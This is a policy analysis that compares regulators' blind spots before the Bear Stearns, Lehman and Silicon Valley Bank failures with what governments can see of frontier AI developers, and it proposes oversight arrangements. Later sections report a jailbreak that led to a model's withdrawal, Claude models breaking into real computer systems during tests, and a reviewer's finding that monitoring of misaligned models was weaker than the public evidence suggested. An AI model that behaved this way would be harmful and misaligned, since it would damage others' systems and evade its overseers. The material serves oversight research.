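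The SEC also refused to give the New York Fed its two draft reviews of the investment banks' liquidity and commercial property. Valukas does not date the New York Fed's request, so the first refusal may have come before the agreement. But the SEC was still withholding the reviews on 15 September, ten weeks after it had promised to share its analysis on request, so the FCIC went too far in writing that the agreement had remedied the lack of communication.

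The SEC had some reason to hold back a draft, since another agency might have acted on a wrong number, but it could have marked the figures as provisional. The comparison of property holdings would have been particularly useful, because commercial property was Lehman's greatest weakness. By 7 July, the day the other two agencies signed their agreement, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised Lehman's savings bank, had concluded that Lehman was "materially overexposed" to commercial property. Valukas could not establish that anyone made Lehman do anything about it.

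New York Fed staff gave Valukas two reasons for not volunteering what they knew about Lehman's liquidity to the SEC. The SEC was Lehman's main regulator, so they felt no duty to pass the information on, and the SEC did not always share information with them. One staff member said there "was not a warm audience" for sharing between the agencies.

Bernanke (2010), in *Lessons from the failure of Lehman Brothers*, described cooperation with the SEC more favorably, as "generally quite good". He noted that the agencies had run stress tests together and jointly urged Lehman to correct the shortfalls. Both accounts can be true. The stress tests worked fairly well because Lehman gave both agencies the same figures at the same time. The failures mostly involved conclusions that one agency had reached by itself, which the routine did not require it to send to the other.

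Neither agency knew about Repo 105, an accounting device that Lehman used to remove up to $50 billion of assets from its books at the end of a quarter. Lehman recorded certain repo loans as sales, used the cash to pay off debts, and bought the securities back soon afterwards. Bernanke said that knowing this would not have materially changed the Federal Reserve's view of Lehman, because it already thought the bank had far too little capital and liquidity. If he was right, officials would have reached the same conclusion even with complete figures, and their difficulty was deciding what to do about Lehman's weakness.

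### What officials did with the information

Senior officials were worried about Lehman well before September. On 13 June Donald Kohn, the Federal Reserve's vice chairman, wrote to Bernanke that the question was "when and how" Lehman would go out of business, not whether. Paulson repeatedly urged Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, to raise capital, find a partner or sell the firm, and Geithner gave him similar advice. Lehman raised about $6 billion in June but did not find a buyer.

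The information also helped officials prepare. In July William Dudley of the New York Fed proposed copying the Bear Stearns rescue by having a new company take $60 billion of Lehman's hardest-to-sell assets. Lehman would provide $5 billion of its equity and the Federal Reserve would lend or guarantee the rest. Other staff worked out how the New York Fed could cover the daytime loans if a clearing bank refused to make them. Patrick Parkinson of the Federal Reserve Board objected that the new overnight lending program made such a refusal unnecessary, and suggested telling JPMorgan that refusing would be "unforgiveable". Officials carried out neither plan. On 10 September New York Fed staff drafted an agenda for a meeting of Wall Street's largest banks to consider funding Lehman together, which took place that weekend.

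All this was more preparation than anyone had made for Bear, but it did not increase Lehman's usable cash in August or reveal to its lenders that the published figure was wrong.

Officials disagree about whether anyone could have done more. Bernanke testified that no agency had enough authority to make Lehman operate safely. He had placed two employees at the bank, who could gather information but could not regulate Lehman's disclosures. Valukas complained that the agencies all monitored Lehman but none regulated it. He thought the SEC clearly had the authority, because Lehman had accepted its supervision in writing and would have faced European regulators if it withdrew.

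The evidence supports Valukas on the narrow question of what belonged in the pool. In 2005 the SEC objected when Lehman counted a $1.5 billion credit line, and in late 2007 or early 2008 it asked Lehman to remove some commercial paper. Lehman complied both times. The SEC could have asked it to remove the Citigroup deposit too. Matthew Eichner, who helped run the program, told Valukas that the SEC used a stricter definition of liquidity than the banks did, and that it was comfortable letting them publish figures they had worked out with their accountants.

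The SEC had no written rule on how quickly a bank had to be able to turn the assets in its liquidity pool into cash. Eichner remembered telling Lehman that the limit was 24 hours, but Tonucci thought it was five days. Schapiro (2010), in *Testimony Concerning the Lehman Brothers Examiner's Report*, acknowledged that the standards were unclear and that practice varied from bank to bank. She had become the SEC's chairman in 2009, so she was not defending her own decisions. She also thought the staff had been too ready to believe what Lehman told them.

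There was a good argument for saying nothing in late August, because lenders might have left at once if Lehman had suddenly cut its published pool from $42 billion to $35 billion. The argument is much weaker for June, when the SEC first knew about the Citigroup deposit. Taking $2 billion out of a record pool of $45 billion would probably have alarmed few people, and it would have established that money held by a clearing bank did not count. Each later demand for collateral would then have reduced the published figure as it happened. That would have given Lehman a reason to raise more cash during the summer and its lenders a better idea of its condition.

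The agencies' silence also made it harder to hold anyone responsible. Valukas found too little evidence to support a claim that Lehman's officers had breached their duties to the company in how they reported the pool. He reasoned in part that no rule defined a liquidity pool, and that the SEC and the New York Fed had known about some of the doubtful assets without telling Lehman to correct its figures.

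Better reporting might not have saved Lehman. Bernanke testified that by the final weekend it needed a large amount of capital and an open-ended guarantee of its debts, and that no agency had the power to provide either. The New York Fed did lend Lehman's broker-dealer $28 billion against $31.7 billion of collateral on the day the parent went bankrupt, so it could value and accept many of the group's securities. Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in a 2018 book that the whole group had enough collateral for a loan, and that officials had not based their decision against one on an analysis of that collateral. Bernanke maintained that a loan would only have paid off the lenders who left first. Settling this would require valuing the parent's property and private loans, but the New York Fed's haircut calculations in July had covered only the securities that Lehman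 pledged in US repo.

### The end of the CSE program

Cox closed the SEC's supervision program on 26 September 2008, by which time it had no independent investment banks left to supervise. Bear Stearns belonged to JPMorgan, Lehman was bankrupt, and Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies five days earlier, which put them under the Federal Reserve's supervision.

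Cox blamed the program's voluntary basis. Schapiro agreed that letting the banks choose their regulator had been a mistake, but she also criticized how the SEC had run the program. The program had about 21 staff at the end, ten of whom monitored the banks. Early in 2008 the SEC began an inspection to compare how the banks managed their liquidity pools, but had not finished it when the program closed. The SEC also inspected how the banks valued their assets and found that Lehman's valuation team was too small, but never formally presented this finding to Lehman.

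### The permanent arrangements

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a council of regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the Treasury secretary chairs. The council can place a large financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision even if the company owns no bank. It used this power on four companies, including the insurer AIG, but by October 2018 none was still under that supervision. The Act also set up the Office of Financial Research within the Treasury, with the power to demand data from financial companies. Finally, the Act let the government take over and wind down a failing company whose bankruptcy would endanger the financial system, an option officials did not have for Bear or Lehman.

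Congress meanwhile restricted emergency lending. Under the amended Section 13(3), the Federal Reserve may lend only through a program open to a broad group of borrowers, and only with the Treasury secretary's approval. It may not lend to an insolvent firm or design a program to take assets off one company's books. The loan to Bear on 14 March 2008 and the purchase of its mortgages through Maiden Lane would both be illegal today. Because it must exclude insolvent firms, the Federal Reserve now has to know more about a borrower than it did in 2008. But Congress allowed it to rely on the chief executive's certification that the firm is solvent, which offers little protection if the chief executive is too optimistic.

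The most direct remedy for what the Federal Reserve could not see in March 2008 is a form called FR 2052a. It developed from the daily liquidity figures that supervisors began collecting from the largest firms around the time of the crisis, and took roughly its present shape at the end of 2015. A bank lists the cash it expects to receive and pay out, day by day for the first 60 days and in longer periods after that. It breaks the amounts down by currency, type of lender and type of collateral, and reports separately for its main subsidiaries. If Bear had filed this form, an official could have looked up how much repo fell due the next morning and how much of it was backed by mortgage securities.

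The form also addresses Lehman's trick by requiring banks to separate the assets they are free to sell from those they have pledged. A related rule, the liquidity coverage ratio, requires large banks to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress, and excludes assets the bank is not free to use. Under that rule, it would be very hard for Lehman to count money that Citigroup would not release without cutting off its services.

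Under rules from 2019, the largest banks file the FR 2052a liquidity report every business day, and most others with at least $100 billion of assets file it monthly. For the repo market as a whole, the Office of Financial Research already collected data on centrally cleared loans. In December 2024 it began collecting daily data on bilateral loans made without a clearing house, the part of the market regulators had known least about in 2008. It started with the biggest dealers and added other large financial firms in 2025. The data include haircuts and the names of the borrower and lender.

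Regulators still have only partial data on some large borrowers. FR 2052a does not cover securities firms outside bank groups, and several of these, including Jefferies and Cantor Fitzgerald, have been primary dealers. Hedge funds appear in the repo data as borrowers, but the data do not show how much cash they have left. The funds report confidentially to the SEC. Since December 2023, advisers to the largest funds have also had to report events such as extreme losses or a sharp rise in the collateral that lenders demand within 72 hours of their occurring, which is longer than Bear took to lose most of its cash.

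### Silicon Valley Bank

The Lehman case does not rule out that a single agency with full legal authority would have acted. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed on 10 March 2023, tests this possibility because the Federal Reserve supervised both the bank and its parent company and could lend to the bank through the discount window.

Silicon Valley Bank, in California, served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets tripled from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021 as its customers deposited the money they had raised. The bank put much of this money into long-term government-backed securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, the unrecorded losses on the securities it planned to hold to maturity were almost as large as its equity. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit and were at risk if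 the bank failed.

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. The two amounts together were more than four-fifths of its deposits. By comparison, Bear's liquidity pool fell by $10.4 billion on its worst day. Even a daily report would have reached supervisors only after the first $40 billion had gone, and Silicon Valley Bank was too small to be required to file FR 2052a daily.

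But the supervisors had plenty of earlier warning. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of the Fed's conduct that April. He reported that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings, which are formal notices of problems a bank has to fix, when it failed. That was about three times as many as similar banks had. Six came from a November 2021 liquidity review, which criticized the bank's stress tests and emergency funding plan. The supervisors still kept rating its liquidity as satisfactory.

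From the summer of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests. It made some efforts to obtain more funding, but it also switched to milder assumptions in the tests, as Lehman had done in 2008. It did not test its ability to borrow from the discount window in 2022, and when the run came it could not move enough collateral there in time. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, supervisors noticed the bank's exposure to rising interest rates but made no formal finding. In November 2022 they decided to issue one, but they had not done so when the bank failed.

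Barr's review gives several explanations for the delay. As the bank grew, it passed from one supervisory team to another, and the new team took time to form its own judgement. Staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. A 2018 law and the Federal Reserve's rules under it had also relaxed the requirements for banks of this size. Barr's staff estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the liquidity they required in December 2022, and 17 percent in February 2023.

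The last point has limited importance, because the liquidity coverage ratio assumes that a bank loses only part of its uninsured business deposits over 30 days. A bank that met it in full could still not have paid out four-fifths of its deposits in two days. A breach in December would have been useful mainly because supervisors could not easily have ignored it. Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, objected that Barr had produced the review quickly, without the other governors and from a limited number of unattributed interviews, and she called for an independent investigation. The claim that a change of culture made supervisors timid depends on those interviews, though the list of open findings does not.

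Bowman succeeded Barr in 2025. That autumn she told examiners to concentrate on serious financial risks and spend less time on faults in a bank's procedures. She also announced that the Board's supervision staff would shrink by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. The new focus could help with a bank like Silicon Valley Bank, where the threat from interest rates was plain and many of the 31 findings concerned governance and controls. But the staff cuts make it more likely that a small team will again take over a fast-growing bank it doesn't know.

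At Lehman, each agency could tell itself that acting was the other's job. At Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve had the data, the legal power and the responsibility to act, but was still slow. More information and a clearer mandate were improvements, but in both cases staff could keep studying a problem indefinitely because no warning required them to act by a particular date.

Since 1991, American law has required regulators to take set steps when a bank's capital ratio falls below set levels. Silicon Valley Bank never triggered these steps because its official ratio left out the losses on its bonds. Bear also met its capital requirement until the day it was sold. In 2024 GAO suggested that Congress consider adding triggers based on other signs of trouble. A trigger for liquidity would be harder to design than one for capital. Banks would try to stay just above it, as Lehman did by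 choosing what to count, and depositors might run if they learned that a bank had fallen below it. Supervisors could reduce the risk of a run by setting the trigger high enough that a bank would still have months to arrange longer-term borrowing or sell assets, and by keeping the first steps confidential.

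## What governments can see of AI developers they may have to rescue or restrain

No American agency supervises AI developers as the Federal Reserve supervised Silicon Valley Bank. Which agency would act in an emergency would depend on what went wrong. A developer might run out of money, a service that others rely on might stop, or a model might prove so dangerous that somebody has to withdraw it. Bear Stearns is a close precedent only for the first, and an AI developer would probably run out of money more slowly than Bear did.

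### A developer runs out of money

The Federal Reserve cannot now lend to a single AI developer as it lent to Bear, because Section 13(3) allows only programs open to many borrowers. It could open a program for companies in general, as it did in 2020 when it bought corporate bonds, and a solvent developer might then qualify. The government's power to take over and wind down a failing company covers only financial companies. A developer that ran out of cash would probably enter ordinary bankruptcy, unless Congress voted money for it.

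Federal support for AI developers became a public argument in November 2025. *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry* (Tangermann) reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the government might "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". A backstop is a promise to cover losses if a borrower cannot pay. Friar soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and that if one company failed, others would take its place. Other officials said the idea was "not on the table" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

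Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also denied wanting guarantees for its data centers. Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI had nevertheless asked the government to extend its manufacturing incentives to AI data centers. The government can estimate the cost of a tax credit in advance, but a loan guarantee costs little until the borrower fails, when it may cost the public the whole loan.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, was not satisfied, and in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) she asked Sacks and a colleague about any plans to support AI companies with public money. In a January statement from Senator Warren's office (2026), she accepted that loan guarantees were an important tool but objected to taxpayers carrying the risk while executives and investors grew rich.

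Sacks's promise is weak evidence of what an administration would do in a panic. Two weeks before the Bear rescue, the Federal Reserve's vice chairman rejected opening the discount window to investment banks. Sacks's argument about competitors also applies better to customers than to lenders. Bear had four large rivals that could have served its clients, but officials rescued it because they feared what its failure would do to other firms and to the repo market. An official deciding whether to rescue an AI developer would need to know who had lent to it and who depended on its payments.

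### What Anthropic's filing revealed

Anthropic gave officials and everyone else a much better view of its finances on 26 October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) with the SEC, as a company must before it sells shares to the public. On 18 November it set the price at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

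Most of the figures below come from *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The figure for money on hand comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing. The proceeds are the shares Anthropic sold multiplied by the price per share, before fees.

| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | 16.3 |
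| Cost of computing to serve customers, first half of 2026 | 2.4 |
| Cost of computing for research, first half of 2026 | 9.7 |
| Money on hand before the share sale | 131 |
| Proceeds of the share sale | 79 |
| Future cloud computing that Anthropic has agreed to buy | At least 475 |
| The same, including leases of chips | Up to 750 |
| Revenue that customers had already committed to, June 2026 | About 10.8 |

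Anthropic must pay much of its cloud commitments no matter how little computing it uses, while many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers' firm commitments to Anthropic equaled about 2 percent of its cloud commitments. About four-fifths of Anthropic's spending on computing went to research. A company short of money would normally cut research first, but that saves little if it has to pay for the computers anyway.

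This resembles Bear's position in that the income can disappear while the debts remain, but the timing is very different. Bear had to find tens of billions of dollars every morning, whereas a cloud supplier cannot normally demand full payment of a contract overnight. Suppose a developer has $200 billion in cash and earns $60 billion a year from customers who can leave at will. It owes cloud and chip suppliers $70 billion a year and spends another $20 billion on everything else. It loses $30 billion a year, so its cash lasts more than six years. If half the revenue disappears, it loses $60 billion a year and its cash lasts a little over three years.

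The cash could run out faster if the contracts let suppliers demand deposits when they lose confidence in the developer. If suppliers demanded $80 billion from the same developer after its revenue halved, its cash would last two years. An official would need to know when each payment falls due and what could bring it forward. The total commitment is a poor guide, and even careful readers reported it differently. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, while Kahn's upper figure was $750 billion.

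As a listed company, Anthropic now has to publish quarterly accounts and report certain major events within four business days. This schedule may be too slow for a run like Bear's, which lost most of its cash in four days, but adequate for a developer whose problems build over months. The SEC does not vouch for the numbers, and the prospectus warns on its cover that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy. Developers that have not sold shares or bonds to the public do not have to publish such accounts.

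Central banks study the same question by looking at the lenders. In its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half of it coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. It warned that a fall in AI share prices could cause losses on that debt. The Federal Reserve can see part of this borrowing because large banks report their bigger corporate loans to it. This view is indirect, like the one it had of Bear through JPMorgan. It leaves out much of the lending by bondholders and private credit funds, and it does not show how much cash a developer has each day.

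### A service that others depend on stops

Businesses that pay by usage brought Anthropic about $13.1 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. Some could manage without its models for a week, while others may have built them into work that cannot wait. In an emergency, this difference matters more than the revenue, but Anthropic's accounts cannot show it.

No federal agency is responsible for keeping a commercial AI service running. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helps the operators of power grids, hospitals and similar systems deal with attacks and failures, but it cannot order a developer to serve them. Banking regulators have more power in their own field, because a 1962 law lets them examine companies that perform certain services for banks. They might learn a lot about how banks use a developer's models without learning anything about how hospitals use them.

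An insolvent AI developer could keep its service running through bankruptcy if it had, or could borrow, enough to pay its suppliers after filing. American law generally prevents a supplier, such as a cloud provider, from canceling a contract merely because its customer has filed for bankruptcy. Repo lenders like Bear's are exempt from this rule and can seize and sell their collateral at once, so the developer would have a better chance of operating through bankruptcy than Bear did.

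Sacks's point about competitors applies most directly here, because customers can often move to another developer's model. But they can all move only if the other developers have enough spare capacity. Suppose three developers each handle 100 units of work and could handle 125. If one stops, the other two can take on only 50 of its 100 units. A government choosing between supporting the failed service and letting customers move would need those capacity figures, and it would have to decide whether hospitals should get spare capacity before advertising agencies.

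The European Union has some of the information needed to see which financial firms depend on AI developers. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and make it available to supervisors. The United States has no comparable general requirement. A register would still miss some dependence on AI developers, because a bank may buy software from a company that relies on one.

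A service can also stop because the government orders it to, which happened in June 2026.

### A model must be withdrawn

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) gives these dates and calls the administration's new arrangements a licensing system in practice. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the order as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. A service that cannot reliably tell which users are foreign may have to shut out everyone to comply with such a ban.

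Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the decision as arbitrary. According to Transformer, the government had not formally tested the model or agreed on what would make one too dangerous to release, and it apparently issued the order because Amazon had reported a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The withdrawal also disrupted customers. Because the administration was already on bad terms with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether safety was the real motive.

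If the jailbreak exposed a serious danger, the government had good reason to use the power it had before completing a long test. The Federal Reserve did much the same in March 2008. But the Commerce Department then had to rely on information from Amazon, which had its own interests in the matter as one of Anthropic's largest cloud suppliers. JPMorgan was in a similar position when it valued Bear's collateral. Both companies probably knew more than the government, and officials had little time to check what the companies told them.

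The administration could already learn about AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests them when developers agree. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered CAISI models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. Officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports of its reviews while the government put a new executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal story.

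### The unpublished framework

That order, which President Trump signed in June, called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. An article in Just Security notes that the order creates no compulsory license and cites no statute that would permit one. However, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted. After that and the order to Anthropic, a developer might reasonably doubt that it was free to refuse. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

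The CSE program was also voluntary, but the banks could have chosen another supervisor and the SEC hesitated to press them. The AI framework may have the opposite weakness. If the government can block a model without published criteria, developers will probably cooperate, but they may also become careful about what they reveal.

On 4 August the White House reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, cited people briefed on the White House meetings, who said the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but did not clearly define "state of the art". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) added that outsiders did not know which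 "trusted partners" would get early access, or whether these could include foreign governments.

Officials have reason to keep some details secret, because a published test could help a developer tune a model to pass it, and the results might describe how to misuse the model. These reasons do not justify withholding the whole document. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reports that in September even the companies involved were essentially working from memory of its text. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued four federal agencies for the details, including the framework's legal basis. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information.

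The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. The government cannot withdraw such a model once people have copies, so a test before release is its only chance to prevent harm. Open models usually trail the best closed ones, so the omission is less dangerous at first. But they eventually gain the abilities that officials now test for in closed models.

The 30 days of access come late in a model's life, because a developer may already have been using the model for its own research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition of its assessment of catastrophic risks, argues that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, are more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's internal use than through customers' use. An agency that first examines a model a month before release may therefore miss the period that worries the developer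 most.

### What a reviewer learned from withheld examples

Anthropic concludes in its report that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities or severe hidden misalignment, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave. The claim about safeguards matters more as models become more capable.

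METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read an internal version of Anthropic's risk report with examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

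An official who read only the two conclusions would see agreement. But the reasons matter a great deal for the next decision, because a risk that is low because capabilities are limited may not stay low in the next model. An official who trusted the monitoring might allow a more capable successor, but after seeing the examples might ask for better monitoring first. The final figure from Lehman's stress tests also meant little without the assumptions behind it.

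METR called its review relatively lightweight and based it on the internal report alone, so it could not check Anthropic's account against the company's records. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. It redacted nothing, and METR says it did not change any conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

METR had much deeper access for two assessments it published on 5 November. These concerned the use of AI to speed up AI research, which could make models more capable faster than safeguards improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's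 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a government office that can protect secrets. METR works with developers by agreement and cannot give them orders, so its deeper knowledge helps in an emergency only if it reaches someone who can.

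Outside scrutiny can also improve what a developer knows about itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three cases by scanning about 141,000 records of its models' work. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering records for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar or greater severity.

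### What developers must report

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require the largest developers to report some of this information. New York's will not apply until January 2027.

| Law | What the developer reports | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Critical safety incidents | The state Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
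| The same | An incident that puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| The same | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models | The state Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
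| The EU's AI Act | That a model meets the threshold for "systemic risk" | The European Commission | Two weeks |
| The same | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |

California's quarterly summaries come closest to filling the gap in the federal framework, because they cover models that a developer uses internally. But METR's experience suggests that the important evidence may be in the examples, which a summary may omit. The state may pass the reports to the federal government but does not have to, so federal officials depend on the state's judgement about what to share, as the Federal Reserve depended on the SEC's.

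The incident reports are also limited, because a developer can report only what it has noticed. Anthropic did not find the January break-in until August, so the reporting period could not have started before then. Even then, California probably would not have required a report, because its definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, with a separate category for models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways.

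To decide which developers their laws cover, California and the EU start with a threshold for the amount of computing used to train a model. Tech Policy Press observes that regulators can measure computing before training begins, but that developers can keep a model under the threshold or make it more capable afterwards with little extra computing. It recommends using the threshold as a first screen, alongside incident reports and tests for dangerous capabilities.

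The EU requires reports from AI developers, and since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and order its provider to restrict or withdraw it. The American states collect reports but did not give the offices that receive them a similar power to order withdrawals. The Commerce Department has withdrawn models, although no law guarantees that it will receive reports. None of the three laws requires developers to report regularly how much cash they have or which customers could not manage without them.

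For the United States, the position in early December 2026 is as follows.

| Emergency | Who would act | Data the government can get now | Data it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer runs out of money | A bankruptcy court; Congress, if it voted money; the Federal Reserve, only through a broad program | Accounts of listed developers; large banks' loans | Daily cash; comparable accounts for private developers; a full list of lenders |
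| A service stops | No single agency; the cybersecurity agency and industry regulators could help | Banking regulators' examinations of some suppliers | Which customers depend on which models, how fast they could switch, and rivals' spare capacity |
| A model proves dangerous | The Commerce Department, through export controls | Voluntary tests and up to 30 days' access before release; California's reports, if the state shares them | Regular evidence from internal use; incidents developers have missed; examples they withhold |

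## How an AI overseer could secure the data before an emergency

After the run on Bear Stearns, the Federal Reserve first offered the other investment banks loans, then sent in examiners, and only months later signed an agreement on sharing data. An agency responsible for overseeing AI developers would do better to reverse this order. No American agency has that job, so "the overseer" here means whichever one gets it.

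Several authors have drawn lessons for AI from bank supervision. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* (Wills) argues for giving officials broad access to information and the discretion to act on it, because nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts the banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis to models that developers use internally. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asks who outside a developer could stop it. These authors worry mainly about dangerous models. The steps below on cash, suppliers and hospitals go beyond their proposals, as do the parallels with Bear Stearns and Lehman.

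Three bills before Congress would build parts of such a system, but none was law as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Bill | Who would test models | How the government could stop one | Weakness in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a release, and could issue emergency orders almost at once | Most other measures would take 18 months to start |
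| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | A developer would need approval before releasing a model | Approval comes at release, perhaps after months of internal use |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | The regulator could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |

Nothing in their comparison concerns a developer's cash or the customers who depend on it.

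### Naming the firms and the emergencies

A law can cover models above some threshold, such as the amount of computing used to train them, or it can cover companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, prefer to cover large developers. They are probably right for the emergencies considered here, because the company signs the cloud contracts and runs out of money. Mehta proposes a special tier for developers whose failure would do wide damage because of their capabilities, share of computing or place in other firms' systems.

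The list of companies would be short: *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts three to six American companies at the frontier. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank groups. At that rate, supervising six AI companies would take 90 to 120 people. The SEC had about 13 monitors for five investment banks.

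The overseer should also list some companies that don't build models, such as cloud providers. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) warns that if many institutions rely on the same cloud providers or model vendors, one failure could disrupt them all at once. A cloud provider could determine whether a developer survives, much as JPMorgan, Bear's clearing bank, could have determined whether Bear did.

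The government has to name who would act in each emergency, because that determines which data are worth collecting. The SEC, for example, collected its data on Bear to protect customers, not to judge who else a default would hurt.

### The right to inspect

An overseer could get access to a developer's data most quickly by agreement. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, access like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. But Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)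 and other groups told the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited bank supervision as a precedent for these evaluators. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, finds the comparison misleading. A bank examiner can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or, in extreme cases, close it, while the evaluators could only investigate and report. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarized the CNBC story containing her comments in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026).

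Rosenbacke and colleagues agree with Hill about the weakness, but think a contract could supply some of the missing power. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumors spread and suspended or expelled those that failed. That worked because a bank needed the clearing house to do business. A developer can operate without its evaluator, so a contract would need a penalty other than suspension or expulsion.

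The government could use its position as a customer to get this data, much as the New York Fed could have used its power to choose primary dealers. A federal agency that buys AI services could ask a developer for regular figures on its cash and cloud contracts as a condition of the purchase, probably without a new law. A developer could refuse and lose the sale, so this would suit routine reports better than unwelcome inspections, for which the overseer needs a statute.

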